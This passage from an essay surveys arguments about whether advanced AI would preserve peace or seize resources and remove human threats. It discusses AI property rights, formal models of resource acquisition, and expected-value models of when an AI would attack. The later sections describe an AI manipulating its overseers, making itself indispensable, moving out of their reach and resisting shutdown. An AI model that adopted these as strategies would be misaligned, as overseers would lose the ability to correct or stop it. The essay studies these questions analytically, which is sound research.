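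Even if this works, it may be a poor substitute for an AI that cares about us. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* compares what a person gains by trading with the world economy to what they would gain if the world economy's "most heartfelt wish" were to please them. A reader of Hanson's post asked why engineers who could make robots value obeying the law would not also give them other good values. Hanson's proposal has an advantage over both alternatives if robots with no special regard for the law would still obey it. But he says little in his post about why the strong would obey a law that protected the weak.

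*Might law save us from uncaring AI?* argues that without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants and everyone suffers from the fighting. Law is a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack, so anyone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade most of the powerful to change sides together. Each approach to a possible ally risks exposure and punishment, and the risk grows with the size of the conspiracy. Even if the conspirators succeeded, they would belong to a smaller group that had shown it would rob its own members, and many of them could reasonably fear being robbed next.

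None of this requires compassion, so it could apply to machines. But the post admits that human law may owe some of its stability to empathy and conformity, and that the two are hard to separate. The best test would be how societies treat people most others would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. The author had the impression that even these people usually fare much better than they would without law, but had not looked into this extensively.

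### Assadi's argument from the fear of being next

Guive Assadi develops this idea into a policy in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI laboratories. He starts by asking why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at roughly a trillion dollars. They could change the law and would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would then wonder whether they were next, and would have less reason to work or invest.

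Applied to AI, the argument goes as follows.

1. Many AIs earn wages and own property under the same legal system as people.
2. Some of them, strong enough to take everything that humans own, consider doing so.
3. The other AIs would see that the law no longer protected owners who could not defend themselves.
4. AIs that expected to be weak one day would work and invest less, since they might lose whatever they gained.
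5. If the resulting losses exceeded the value of the humans' property, the strong AIs would do better to leave it alone.

AIs' fear that their own property will be seized next protects people best when people own little compared with the AIs. Suppose AIs own 95 per cent of the world's wealth and would divide people's 5 per cent in proportion to their own holdings. An AI with 95 units would then have 100. If the seizure added more than a 5 per cent chance that the AI would later lose everything, its expected wealth would fall below 95, and it would have been better off obeying the law. If people still owned half of everything, the seizure would double each AI's wealth, and the added risk would have to exceed 50 per cent. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property in any case.

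Assadi's main historical evidence is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops. In an interview about the essay, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war after its losses in the First World War, so the policy can't account for the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks were also taking crops and factories from people whose work the economy needed, whereas Assadi's argument is supposed to hold even when people do no useful work and live entirely on rents and dividends. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's case for AI rights, by contrast, assumes that AIs would still want to buy human labour.

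Assadi argues that AIs could have motives to cooperate and obey the law without sharing human instincts. Hunter-gatherers lived with very limited property rights, and some groups ridiculed, shunned or even killed skilled hunters who refused to share. He infers that secure property solves a coordination problem, and that agents with quite different desires could adopt it. For example, an AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips.

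However, the argument depends on several conditions. There must be many AIs, none of which can defeat the rest alone. They must have lasting goals, since an AI without them has no reason to save. Assadi didn't think Claude 4.5 Opus, an advanced model when he wrote, had such goals yet. Money must also help the AIs achieve their goals, and he sees no prospect of bargaining with an AI that wants above all to hurt people. The AIs must also have developed within the human legal system and have property to lose. A sudden leap in one AI's abilities would remove most of these conditions. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of self-sustaining, explosive progress in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because he expected shortages of chips and data to slow it.

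### Would useful AIs fear becoming useless?

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for the podcast in February 2026, asked him why a productive AI would identify with unproductive humans, since the AIs could agree to take property only from those who had contributed nothing. Assadi replied that an AI that is useful today will later become obsolete. If it had saved its wages, it would then be in the same position as the humans, so it would not want a rule that those who don't work lose their property. Its uncertainty about its own future would act like Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will have.

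Assadi anticipated the objection that AIs might avoid obsolescence through upgrades, and asked why people could not be upgraded too. Filan answered that designers can make an AI easy to modify, but nobody designed the human brain to be modified. This is a serious problem for Assadi, because an AI that can count on staying useful has little reason to protect those who are obsolete. He did not rest his case on human upgrades, and the argument depends more on how confident AIs would be that upgrades would keep them useful.

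They also discussed AIs that were as capable as any AI could be, and so would never become obsolete. Assadi said that these might still fear a general strike. Suppose the strongest AIs did 60 per cent of the world's work and weaker AIs did the rest. If the strongest took everything from humans, the weaker AIs might demand higher wages or refuse to work. Filan answered that the strongest could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the same computers, an option that human conquerors never had. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy those computers first. He added that an efficient economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, so the strongest AIs would end up having to build more of them.

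A further objection is that people eat pigs without worrying that this sets a bad example for AIs that may one day be stronger than people. Assadi replied that animals don't keep any agreement about violence, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs would know that stronger AIs were coming. He also wondered whether the argument should make him a vegetarian again. The example suggests that an agent may need to take the threat of stronger successors very seriously before it changes how it treats those weaker than itself.

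Assadi's reading of history is more favourable. He pointed out that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that the Mongols gave up a plan to turn northern China into pasture when an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax its people instead. But the Mongols changed course because their subjects produced something to tax. Assadi conceded that British settlers in Tasmania expropriated almost everything, but he stressed the enormous technological gap and the absence of a shared legal system.

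The United States' removal of the Cherokee fits his theory less well. He regards it as irrational because it taught other tribes that they couldn't trust American treaties, which made later wars more costly. Yet the United States went on to take most of the continent. There is also little sign that white landowners stopped investing for fear of losing their own land, since they could see that the government was choosing its targets by race and that they were safe.

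The Cherokee case also made Filan worry that one theft might lead to others. If each of 200 AIs had a 0.5 per cent chance of deciding to seize human property, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. Once one had succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

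He put the risk of human extinction or slavery at roughly 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. He also expected wars and some seizures of property to continue, so his argument is mainly about complete expropriation. AIs could take a tenth of what people own without frightening one another very much, as governments do now when they raise taxes.

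### A law for AIs alone

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could have property rights among themselves without extending them to humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page on their book's website, they doubt that there would be a society of AIs at all. One AI might gain control of the world before it had rivals, or several might merge or build a joint successor to serve all their goals. But even if many AIs lived under a common law, they could agree to respect one another's property and take ours. Taking ours needn't make them distrust one another, just as someone who sees a farmer collect eggs from his hens doesn't conclude that he will steal from his neighbours.

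They also expect AIs to have better ways of establishing trust. An AI might let another inspect its mind, redesign itself so that others could verify its honesty, or help build a third AI that both sides trusted to enforce a deal. People probably couldn't take part, because they lack the skill to tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare our prospects to those of mice who legally own most of a city and make its decisions by running across a board. We can predict that the human residents would eventually stop obeying the mice, though not when.

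Assadi answers that greater intelligence would not remove every obstacle to agreement. Fully rational parties can fail to reach a deal because each has information it can't safely reveal. They can also face a *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one can't be trusted to keep it later. Neural networks are hard to understand even when their internals can be inspected, so AIs might prove little by sharing theirs. If they built an enforcer together, one side might plant a hidden flaw in it. If trust among AIs remains imperfect, they would still have to judge one another partly by past conduct, including any theft of human property.

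He also argues that people wouldn't need to understand the most advanced arrangements to keep the simpler ones. Someone who sells ice cream on a beach may not understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, but Amazon doesn't seize their cart. The comparison shows that unequal parties can live under one law. It is weaker evidence about whether the stronger party would keep that law if it made the rules, since Amazon answers to courts and police it doesn't control.

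The two sides disagree most sharply about what the other AIs would infer from the theft. Farmers can take eggs from hens without alarming other farmers, because no farmer expects to become a hen. Similarly, an AI might expect to become obsolete but not to become human, and a law that protected all AIs would still protect it once it was obsolete. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* concedes that if the boundary around the victims is obvious enough, robbing them may look like a special case that sets no precedent. The post therefore recommends a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations, with no separate laws for each group. Assadi similarly hopes for firms and alliances that mix people and AIs, and warns that denying AIs any rights would encourage them to unite against us.

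Under an AI-only law, the weaker AIs still have to trust the stronger ones to stop at excluding humans. They may reasonably doubt AIs that have just broken a wider promise. But the line between humans and AIs is easy to see and hard to cross, which makes it a more believable stopping place than Alaska's border. Assadi's argument is more convincing if people and AIs have worked in the same organisations for decades than if they have always been separate.

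### Subgoals that must not wreck one another

Law restrains an agent through what others might do. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) look for a source of restraint in the agent's own plans. They imagine a cook whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake. The cook doesn't care if the oven melts after the cake is done, but would care very much while out buying cocoa powder, because the cake still needs an oven. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore carries an unstated condition that the cook should not make the rest of the plan much harder.

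By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted electricity in order to prove theorems would not wreck its chip factory to get it. The more things its plan required, the more it would have to leave in working order. Instrumental goals differ from final goals in this way, which counts against picturing an AI that pursues resources or survival with no regard for anything else.

This reasoning gives less protection to people whom the plan doesn't need. Suppose a cook needs eggs, milk and a wood-burning oven, the wood runs out, and the neighbour has a wooden fence. Burning the fence leaves the eggs, the milk and the oven untouched, so the plan gives the cook no reason to spare it. The cook would have a reason if the neighbour supplied the eggs or could call the police, but those reasons come from dependence and law, and the dependence lasts only until the cook has enough eggs.

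Wentworth and Lorell also speculated about an AI with only instrumental goals, and so no final goal that could justify wrecking everything else. Such an AI might leave people's projects alone if its designers had made those projects part of the larger plan it had to respect. An AI with a final goal of its own, such as proving theorems, would have no reason to include people's projects in its plans unless they served that goal.

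## The case that an AI would seize resources and remove threats

Proponents of the classical view expect a powerful AI to treat people much as a cook who needs wood might treat a neighbour's fence. The cook has nothing against an orderly neighbourhood, but burns the fence because the wood is useful and the plan doesn't depend on leaving the fence up. These proponents can accept that the AI would want peace, reliable machinery and a suitable physical environment. They reject the fifth premise of the stability argument, that the AI would do best by preserving the society and planet it finds. It might achieve lasting stability more easily in a world where nobody was free to interfere, or where there were no people.

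On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that optimists start from a pleasant outcome, such as a world in which AIs keep us around, and then look for reasons why an AI might want it. Yudkowsky and Soares instead start from the AI's goal and ask what would achieve it most efficiently. For example, they argue that even if varied perspectives lead to better decisions, an AI wouldn't need human advisers, because it could design a range of AI minds that would be more varied than people and take less energy to run. This argument assumes an AI that can already build such minds and run them without our help, so it applies to a later stage than Heninger's argument about chips and power stations.

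### A universe of regions and resources

Critics of the classical view doubted that an AI with no interest in people would trouble them. The physicist Frank Tipler claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to work out when an agent would leave humanity alone. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI. They said that readers who already found Omohundro's argument obvious would think their theorems trivial. The model is useful mainly because it makes the argument's assumptions explicit.

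The model divides the universe into *n* regions. At each step, region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ and the agent chooses an action *a*ᵢ there. A fixed rule Tᵢ then gives the region's next state, Tᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ). The agent also has a stock of resources, which it divides among the regions. The resources it allots to a region determine which actions it can take there, and each action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources include energy, matter, machines, techniques and the means of reaching a distant region.

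A strategy is a complete list of actions and allotments, ending when the agent halts. It is feasible if the agent has the resources it needs at every step. The agent scores a strategy by the final state of the universe, adding up the value of each region:

U(*s*) = U₁(*s*₁) + U₂(*s*₂) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ).

It then carries out a feasible strategy with the highest score.

The agent is *indifferent* to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same for every state the region could be in. An indifferent agent values an inhabited city there the same as a crater. Its only reason to act in the region is to get resources for use elsewhere.

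### Cheap lunches and free lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action *null* if it produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region that may need resources to start with, but gives back everything it uses and produces something new. Their example is building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy that the panels eventually replace. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves idle.

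One theorem concerns an agent that is indifferent to what happens in a region. If the agent can make a net gain in resources by acting there, and doing so is compatible with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy has the agent act in that region rather than leave it alone.

The proof adds the cheap lunch to an optimal strategy. The other regions end up as before, because the cheap lunch borrows only idle resources and returns them. The state of region *i* doesn't affect the score, so the combined strategy is also optimal. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so if one exists, the result holds whatever the agent wants in the other regions. But the result is weak, because the agent could do equally well by leaving region *i* alone.

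**Theorem 2.** Let *u* be the best score the agent can achieve outside region *i* without any resources from it. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and a compatible cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a plan *b* in the other regions, where

U(*b*) > *u*.

Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*.

**Theorem 3.** Now suppose the agent cares about region *i* to a limited extent. Let Δ*u*ᵢ be the difference in value between the region's best state and its worst. If the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold and

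U(*b*) > *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ,

then every optimal strategy still includes a non-null action there.

Suppose the chess robot can win 100 games on its own power supply, or 130 if it also draws electricity from a valley where people live. If it is indifferent to the valley, it will draw the electricity. If no change to the valley matters to it more than 20 games would, it will still draw the electricity, because doing so wins it 30 more games. If changes to the valley could matter as much as 50 games, Theorem 3 doesn't apply, and the robot might or might not leave the valley alone.

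These theorems are too weak to establish the classical view. A non-null action is any action that yields something new, so opening a shop in the valley counts as much as flattening it. The theorems imply that the agent would use the region, but not that it would ruin it. They also cover only cheap lunches, which by the formal definition must return what they use at every step. This excludes a war that consumes weapons now and yields resources later. It also excludes the solar panels, unless one step is long enough to cover both building them and recovering the energy. The agent might still choose such a war, since it compares all feasible strategies, but to know we would have to work out how much the war would consume and gain.

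### The Bit Universe

The claim that an agent would strip a region bare comes from an example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of *m* bits, and each bit is 0 or 1, which represent two orderly arrangements of matter, or X, which represents disorder. At each step the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into X and releases one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1, or the reverse. The agent wants 1s, and its score is the total number of 1s, with each region's count multiplied by a weight *w*ᵢ for how much the agent cares about that region.

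Suppose there are two regions of three bits each. People live in region H, which reads 1 0 1, and they want it to stay that way. Region G reads 0 0 0. The agent gives G a weight of 1 and H a weight of 0, because it is indifferent to H, and it starts with no energy. If it leaves H alone, it can burn one bit of G and use the energy to turn another into a 1, for a score of 1. If it burns all three bits of H instead, it can turn every bit of G into a 1, for a score of 3. Burning H requires no starting resources, so it is a free lunch. It also scores higher than leaving H alone, so Theorem 2 applies.

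The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions contain at least *m* zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all the bits, or all but one, of a region the agent is indifferent to. It can leave one bit unburned when a leftover 0 elsewhere would work equally well as fuel.

Giving the agent some concern for H does not save the pattern that people like. This is how the same six bits turn out with different weights on H:

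| Weight on H | Best score leaving H alone | Best score overall | H at the end | G at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | X X X | 1 1 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 1 X 1 | 1 1 X |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 1 1 | 1 X X |

With a weight of 0.8, the agent keeps the two 1s in H but burns the 0, which is worth nothing to it. With a weight of 2, it burns two bits of G, using one of them to turn that 0 into a 1. People lose the 0 in every case. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent with its own preferences would either use up our region or remake it to suit itself. Neither is likely to suit us, they argue, because human preferences are complicated and the agent's were formed independently of them.

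However, the agent in this example can get energy from H only by destroying part of it, while the stability argument depends on the possibility that H is useful intact. If each intact bit of H also gave off a unit of energy at every step, the agent could turn all of G into 1s, one bit at a time, without destroying any of H. Whether a real AI would strip the region where people live depends on whether people and their surroundings would be worth more to it intact.

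### Trade with a much stronger agent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that an agent will trade and cooperate as long as it gains more that way than by taking what it wants through force or other means. They accept Waser's claim that intelligent agents tend towards ethical behaviour, and Hall's similar view, only where trade is the easiest way to get resources from people. They think it is reasonable to assume this of a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The assumption would fail for an agent with what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to get its way against all opposition. Such an agent could spread robotic laboratories across the land with little regard for whether people could still live there.

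They give rough figures for the energy available on land to show that the Earth would be worth taking. Sunlight supplies about 10⁷ joules per square metre each day, and plants and other energy-rich living matter store another 10⁸ joules per square metre on average. The stored energy equals only about ten days of sunlight, so an AI seeking energy would gain little by burning the forests and much more, over the years, by covering the ground with solar panels. If Lovelock was right that machines would need living things to keep the planet cool, they would have a reason to hold back, at least until they could use mirrors to cool it instead.

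Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to Tipler that the existence of more energy elsewhere is not enough to protect us. An AI might find it easier to cool its computers in space and collect sunlight in the asteroid belt, and still want the Earth as well. To show that it would leave us alone, one would have to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yielded. They find that hard to believe, given how readily people already draw a surplus from the biosphere.

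The abundance of energy elsewhere matters more if the AI cares about us a little. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose very little by letting that light through. An AI with no interest in us would have no reason to accept even that small loss. But an AI that cared somewhat about the Earth's condition might value it more than the lost light, and then the inequality in Theorem 3 would fail. We would still have to hope that it wanted the Earth to stay roughly as it is, unlike the agent that wanted H to read 1 1 1.

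Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model describes a single agent that finds the best of all possible strategies, which they say amounts to assuming the agent is more or less omniscient. A real AI would have to rely on approximations and might never find the strategy that strips a region of its resources. They still expect a sufficiently powerful AI to do so if it could work out how. They also acknowledge that real physics has no natural boundaries between regions, and that the model is not suited to an agent competing with others as powerful as itself.

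The model is also limited as a guide to stability because its agent stands outside its universe, so a war or a flood cannot damage it. The paper suggests imitating death with a rule that the agent loses all useful actions if certain regions enter certain states, but calls such devices ad hoc. Regions also affect one another only through the resources the agent holds, so disorder in one cannot spread directly to another. The model therefore omits most of what would give an AI a reason to keep the peace. It better describes what an already secure agent would do with its neighbours.

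### When power reverses the choice

An AI that had to fear failure would need to weigh risks as well as gains. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of an attack depends mainly on how the AI values three outcomes: cooperation, a successful attack and a failed one. Let C, W and F be the values of these outcomes to the AI. Let *p* be its chance of success and K the cost of the attempt. It does better to preserve society as long as

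C > *p*W + (1 − *p*)F − K.

W has to include whatever the AI would lose by doing without people, such as their labour and skills.

Suppose an AI wants only to calculate digits of π. It can expect 1,000 trillion digits if it cooperates, 5,000 trillion if it seizes the world's computers and power stations, and none if it tries and fails. Preparing the attempt would reduce its expected total by 200 trillion. If its chance of success is 5 per cent, an attempt is worth 0.05 × 5,000 − 200, or 50 trillion digits, and cooperation is far better. If the AI grows more capable and its chance rises to 60 per cent, an attempt is worth 2,800 trillion. It would then make the attempt even if its new abilities had also doubled what it could expect from cooperation. If cooperation is still worth 1,000 trillion, an attempt becomes the better choice once the chance of success exceeds 24 per cent.

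Shulman drew a partly reassuring conclusion from this kind of comparison. An AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it is less likely to succeed, and so has less motive to try. He suggested that people could lower the risk further by building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what an AI would get from cooperation and from a successful attack. If the π calculator had so little use for extra computers that victory would be worth only 1,050 trillion digits to it, even a certain victory would leave it worse off than cooperating, because preparing for the attack would reduce its total to 850 trillion. This protection would weaken if attacks took less preparation. If preparations reduced the total by only 10 trillion, attacking would be the better choice once the AI was about 96 per cent sure of winning.

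Limiting an AI's demands may also be harder than it looks. Bostrom considers an expected-utility maximiser whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI still has a reason to keep checking if spending resources has no downside and it has no other use for them.

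Bostrom accepts that people might be able to arrange an AI's circumstances so that promoting human welfare is its best way to calculate digits of π, but he worries about what happens when those circumstances change. If the AI came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from continuing to cooperate, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The change could be abrupt even if the AI's power had grown slowly, because a maximiser takes the better option, however small the margin. In the example above, it would cooperate fully at 23 per cent and attack at 25 per cent. People watching for a change in its values would find none, because its goal would be the same throughout.

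A long record of good conduct would therefore be weak evidence about such an AI. It would show that cooperation had served the AI's goals so far, which we might have worked out anyway. The warning applies less to an AI that values keeping its word as an end in itself, though others would need a way to check that it did.

### People as a danger to the AI

An AI could gain safety as well as resources by acting against people, so a wish for stability would give it another reason to do so. MIRI's *The Problem* imagines an AI that wants to move a ball up a hill, and argues that it would treat anyone who got in its way as an obstacle, much like a wall. Switching the AI off or changing its goal would be an obstacle too. Bostrom observes in a footnote that human beings might be potential threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources.

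Unlike a flood, people trying to stop an AI would look for its backup copies after destroying a data centre, and would learn from failed attempts. They could also build another AI. Even an AI that had protected itself against fire, flood and war between states would still share the world with companies able to train a rival with similar abilities and a different goal, and that rival might compete with it for everything it had. To remove that danger, the AI would have to control who could use large numbers of chips, or kill everyone who could use them.

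*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) models how much an AI can expect to lose because humans can intervene. Let X be what the AI could expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, *v* the chance that somebody does, and L the expected loss if they do. The AI can then expect to achieve X − *d*, where *d* = *v*L. It would face the expected loss *d* with almost any goal that takes time and does not itself require people to flourish. If the AI got rid of humanity, it would avoid *d* but lose the electricity, hardware and maintenance that people provide. Clark calls this second loss S, so a successful removal is worth *d* − S to the AI.

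Suppose the π calculator would produce 1,000 trillion digits undisturbed, but there is a 10 per cent chance of an intervention that would reduce its output by 800 trillion. The expected loss, *d*, is 80 trillion, so it can expect to produce 920 trillion. If people's contribution, *S*, is 400 trillion, removing them would leave it with 600 trillion, so even a certain victory that used no resources would be a mistake. If automation cuts their contribution to 30 trillion, the same victory would raise its expected output to 970 trillion. Clark adds that *S* could fall to zero or below for a self-sufficient AI. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe this case, in which people occupy something the AI could use.

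But a failed attempt would provoke the intervention the AI wanted to avoid. Suppose that failure would lose the AI all 1,000 trillion digits and that the attempt itself would lose it 10 trillion. With people's contribution down to 30 trillion, the AI would have to be about 96 per cent sure of success before trying. The off switch alone is therefore a fairly weak reason to attack humanity. It becomes more dangerous if the AI would also gain a lot of resources, or if it can deal with the switch in some quieter way.

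Clark thinks quieter methods deserve more attention. An AI could make itself indispensable, influence the people who oversee it, or move its operations out of their reach. Clark compares such an AI to a company, which almost never tries to overthrow the government but often lobbies it or grows too big for the government to let it fail. An AI that did this might protect peace, industry and the climate very effectively. People would still have the legal right to overrule it, but they would have lost the ability to do so or would never be able to see why they should.

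Clark argues that even an AI that wanted people to be well off might manipulate the few who could stop it. Killing people would defeat its purpose, but manipulating those few might not. Clark assumes that about 20,000 people at AI companies and regulators could stop it, or about one in 400,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people. If the AI weighs everyone's welfare equally and counts manipulation as a harm only to those it manipulates, it will judge the harm tiny compared with what it expects to achieve without interference. The argument fails if the AI counts the loss of human control as a harm to everyone, or refuses to manipulate anyone whatever the benefit.

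The argument also fails if the AI expects people's interventions to help it. Suppose the π calculator would lose 80 trillion digits to unnecessary shutdowns by its overseers but gain 120 trillion because they catch its mistakes. It would then calculate more digits by leaving them in charge. An AI unsure what its goal should be could have a similar reason to preserve people's ability to stop it, since their decision to stop it would be evidence that it was going wrong. Clark leaves open how common AIs without such doubts will be, and claims to have shown only that they would have an incentive to weaken human control, not how strong that incentive would be.

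### Peace under a singleton

Bostrom's footnote about a singleton describes how a ruler might pursue stability once it had dealt with all its rivals. With no arms race to win, it would lack one of the usual reasons for developing weapons. It might forgo weapons that would be dangerous if its rule collapsed, and technologies that would make rebellion easier, even if those technologies had good uses. A singleton with these concerns would have good reason to keep nuclear weapons and engineered viruses out of everybody's hands. This is as close as Bostrom comes to the stability argument, and it includes much of what defenders of that argument hope for.

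By the same reasoning, it might ban private encryption, independent computer networks and research on new AIs, since rebels could use all of them. It might also object to human government itself. The city run by mice, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, suggests that an AI seeking a lasting order could conclude that rule by the weak was bound to break down, and so replace it with something more durable.

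Such an AI might not stop once it had secured the Earth. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence which cared only about its home planet would still have a reason to gather resources from elsewhere in the universe. It could use them to build computers that worked out better uses for the planet, and to keep strengthening the planet's defences. Once it had spacecraft that could repair and copy themselves, it could begin the expansion by launching just one, so even small gains in security might justify the effort. He makes exceptions for agents that can't easily gather resources, and for those whose competitors reached the resources first. He also warns that the possibility of other superintelligences complicates these conclusions in ways nobody fully understands.

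Whether a singleton guarded people or killed them would depend on what it still needed from them. If they ran its power stations and chip plants, it could disarm them, watch them closely and keep them at work. If it had factories that ran without people, guarding them would use resources and gain it nothing.

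## The case that little follows from usefulness alone

The classical view and the stability argument both infer what an AI would do from what would be useful to it. Sceptics accept that survival, resources and peace would be useful to many agents, but doubt that we can predict much from this. Most of them have argued against predictions of takeover, which have attracted more attention than predictions of peacekeeping, but their objections apply to both.

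### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines Bostrom's step from usefulness to pursuit and separates three claims that people often run together:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
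- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a typical argument that leaves out the steps between its premises and its conclusion. The argument is that a very capable AI would have a good instrumental reason to disempower humanity and would be able to, and therefore "it will do so".

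Thorstad uses himself as a counterexample. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. People also differ in how far they will go. Far fewer people rob banks than hope for a monthly salary, as Thorstad does, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing, not only because we expect to fail.

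The stability argument has the same gaps. Peace might be useful to an AI that did nothing to preserve it, and an AI might preserve peace without doing enough to keep people safe. Nearly everyone benefits from peace, but few people spend their working lives preventing wars, partly because they expect others to do it. Thorstad also cites a simple tree-harvesting agent. It learned to chop trees down as fast as possible in surroundings where they were plentiful, and in new surroundings it destroyed the forest. A living forest would have been useful to it, but it had never learned to preserve one. A more capable AI would be less likely to make this mistake, but the example shows that an agent can fail to pursue something it needs.

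An AI that saw peace as useful might still not value it enough to protect it. Suppose an AI has a century of theorem-proving ahead of it, and a border dispute has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a war this year. The war would kill a million people and have a one in a thousand chance of ending the AI's work. The AI's expected loss would be 0.02 × 0.001 × 100 years, or about 18 hours of work, so it would do better to ignore the dispute than to spend a week settling it. The deaths wouldn't change this calculation unless the AI needed those people or cared about them.

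In one respect, Thorstad's objection weakens the prediction of takeover more than the prediction that an AI would value stability. He would not rob a bank, because robbery would violate his values, and mediating in a border dispute would violate far fewer values. An AI with a mixture of goals might therefore have fewer objections to keeping the peace than to seizing power, at least if it could keep the peace without coercion.

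The objection is worse for the stability argument in another respect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about AI risk, which Thorstad discusses, includes the premise that *some* misaligned AIs will seek power over humans, not that most will. One sufficiently powerful AI could cause a catastrophe, so people would be safe only if every AI that powerful spared them, or if others could restrain the exceptions. The danger also builds up over time. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered critics of their work on AI risk by stressing that they were considering possible failures over thousands of years. If the chance of such an exception were only 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over 2,000 years would be about 86 per cent.

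### Agents with more than one final goal

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) applied his objection to the standard argument that an AI would resist being switched off. He stated the argument as follows:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would be more likely to achieve its goal if it preserved itself.
2. So, for a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent with that goal is likely to pursue self-preservation.
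3. So, for a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent with that goal is likely to avoid shutdown.

But an agent may have several final goals. Self-preservation may help with one of them without helping with the whole set, because another goal, such as respecting people's wishes, may conflict with self-preservation. Thorstad therefore replaces "final goals" in the first premise with "sets of final goals". Anyone who defends the new premise has to say what is in the sets and how the agent balances one goal against another.

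Knowing that survival helps Omohundro's chess robot win games isn't enough to predict whether it will guard its plug, because that also depends on its other goals. In the earlier example, the robot could expect 9,000 wins if it left the plug alone and 9,801 if it guarded it. Suppose it also wants to respect its owner's wishes, and the owner has asked it not to guard the plug. If it counts disobedience as equal to losing 1,000 games, guarding is worth 8,801 wins, so it leaves the plug alone. If it counts disobedience as equal to losing 500, guarding is worth 9,301, so it guards the plug.

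Defenders of instrumental convergence can answer part of this objection with arithmetic. Suppose an agent has *k* final goals and adds up their values with positive weights:

U = *w*₁U₁ + *w*₂U₂ + … + *w*ₖUₖ.

If an act raises the expected value of every Uᵢ, it raises the expected value of U whatever the weights are. Having many goals therefore doesn't by itself make the inference fail. It can fail only if at least one goal favours a different act, in which case the result depends on the weights.

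Some goals would give an AI a reason to disrupt peace and order. An AI that wanted to prove theorems and also to help its country win a war would have a reason to wreck the enemy's railways. An AI that wanted to restore a wetland might want to ruin the farms that had replaced it. The stability argument would still apply to these AIs in part, since each would want its own machines and supplies to be safe, but we couldn't use it to predict which side of a conflict they would take.

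Thorstad also argues that to show we couldn't stop an AI from causing an existential catastrophe, one has to show that AIs would avoid shutdown when their own acts were leading to the catastrophe, not just that they would often avoid it. Many final goals would suffer badly in such a catastrophe. The argument would succeed if AIs placed no final value on human welfare or preferences, or if their other goals could often outweigh an existential catastrophe, but Thorstad considers these strong assumptions that need their own support.

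This objection is less reassuring than it may seem. If the chess robot obeys because it cares about its owner's wishes, its good behaviour comes from a final goal, and anyone relying on the robot needs to know it has that goal. But the stability argument was meant to reassure us about AIs whose goals we had got wrong.

### How misaligned would an AI have to be?

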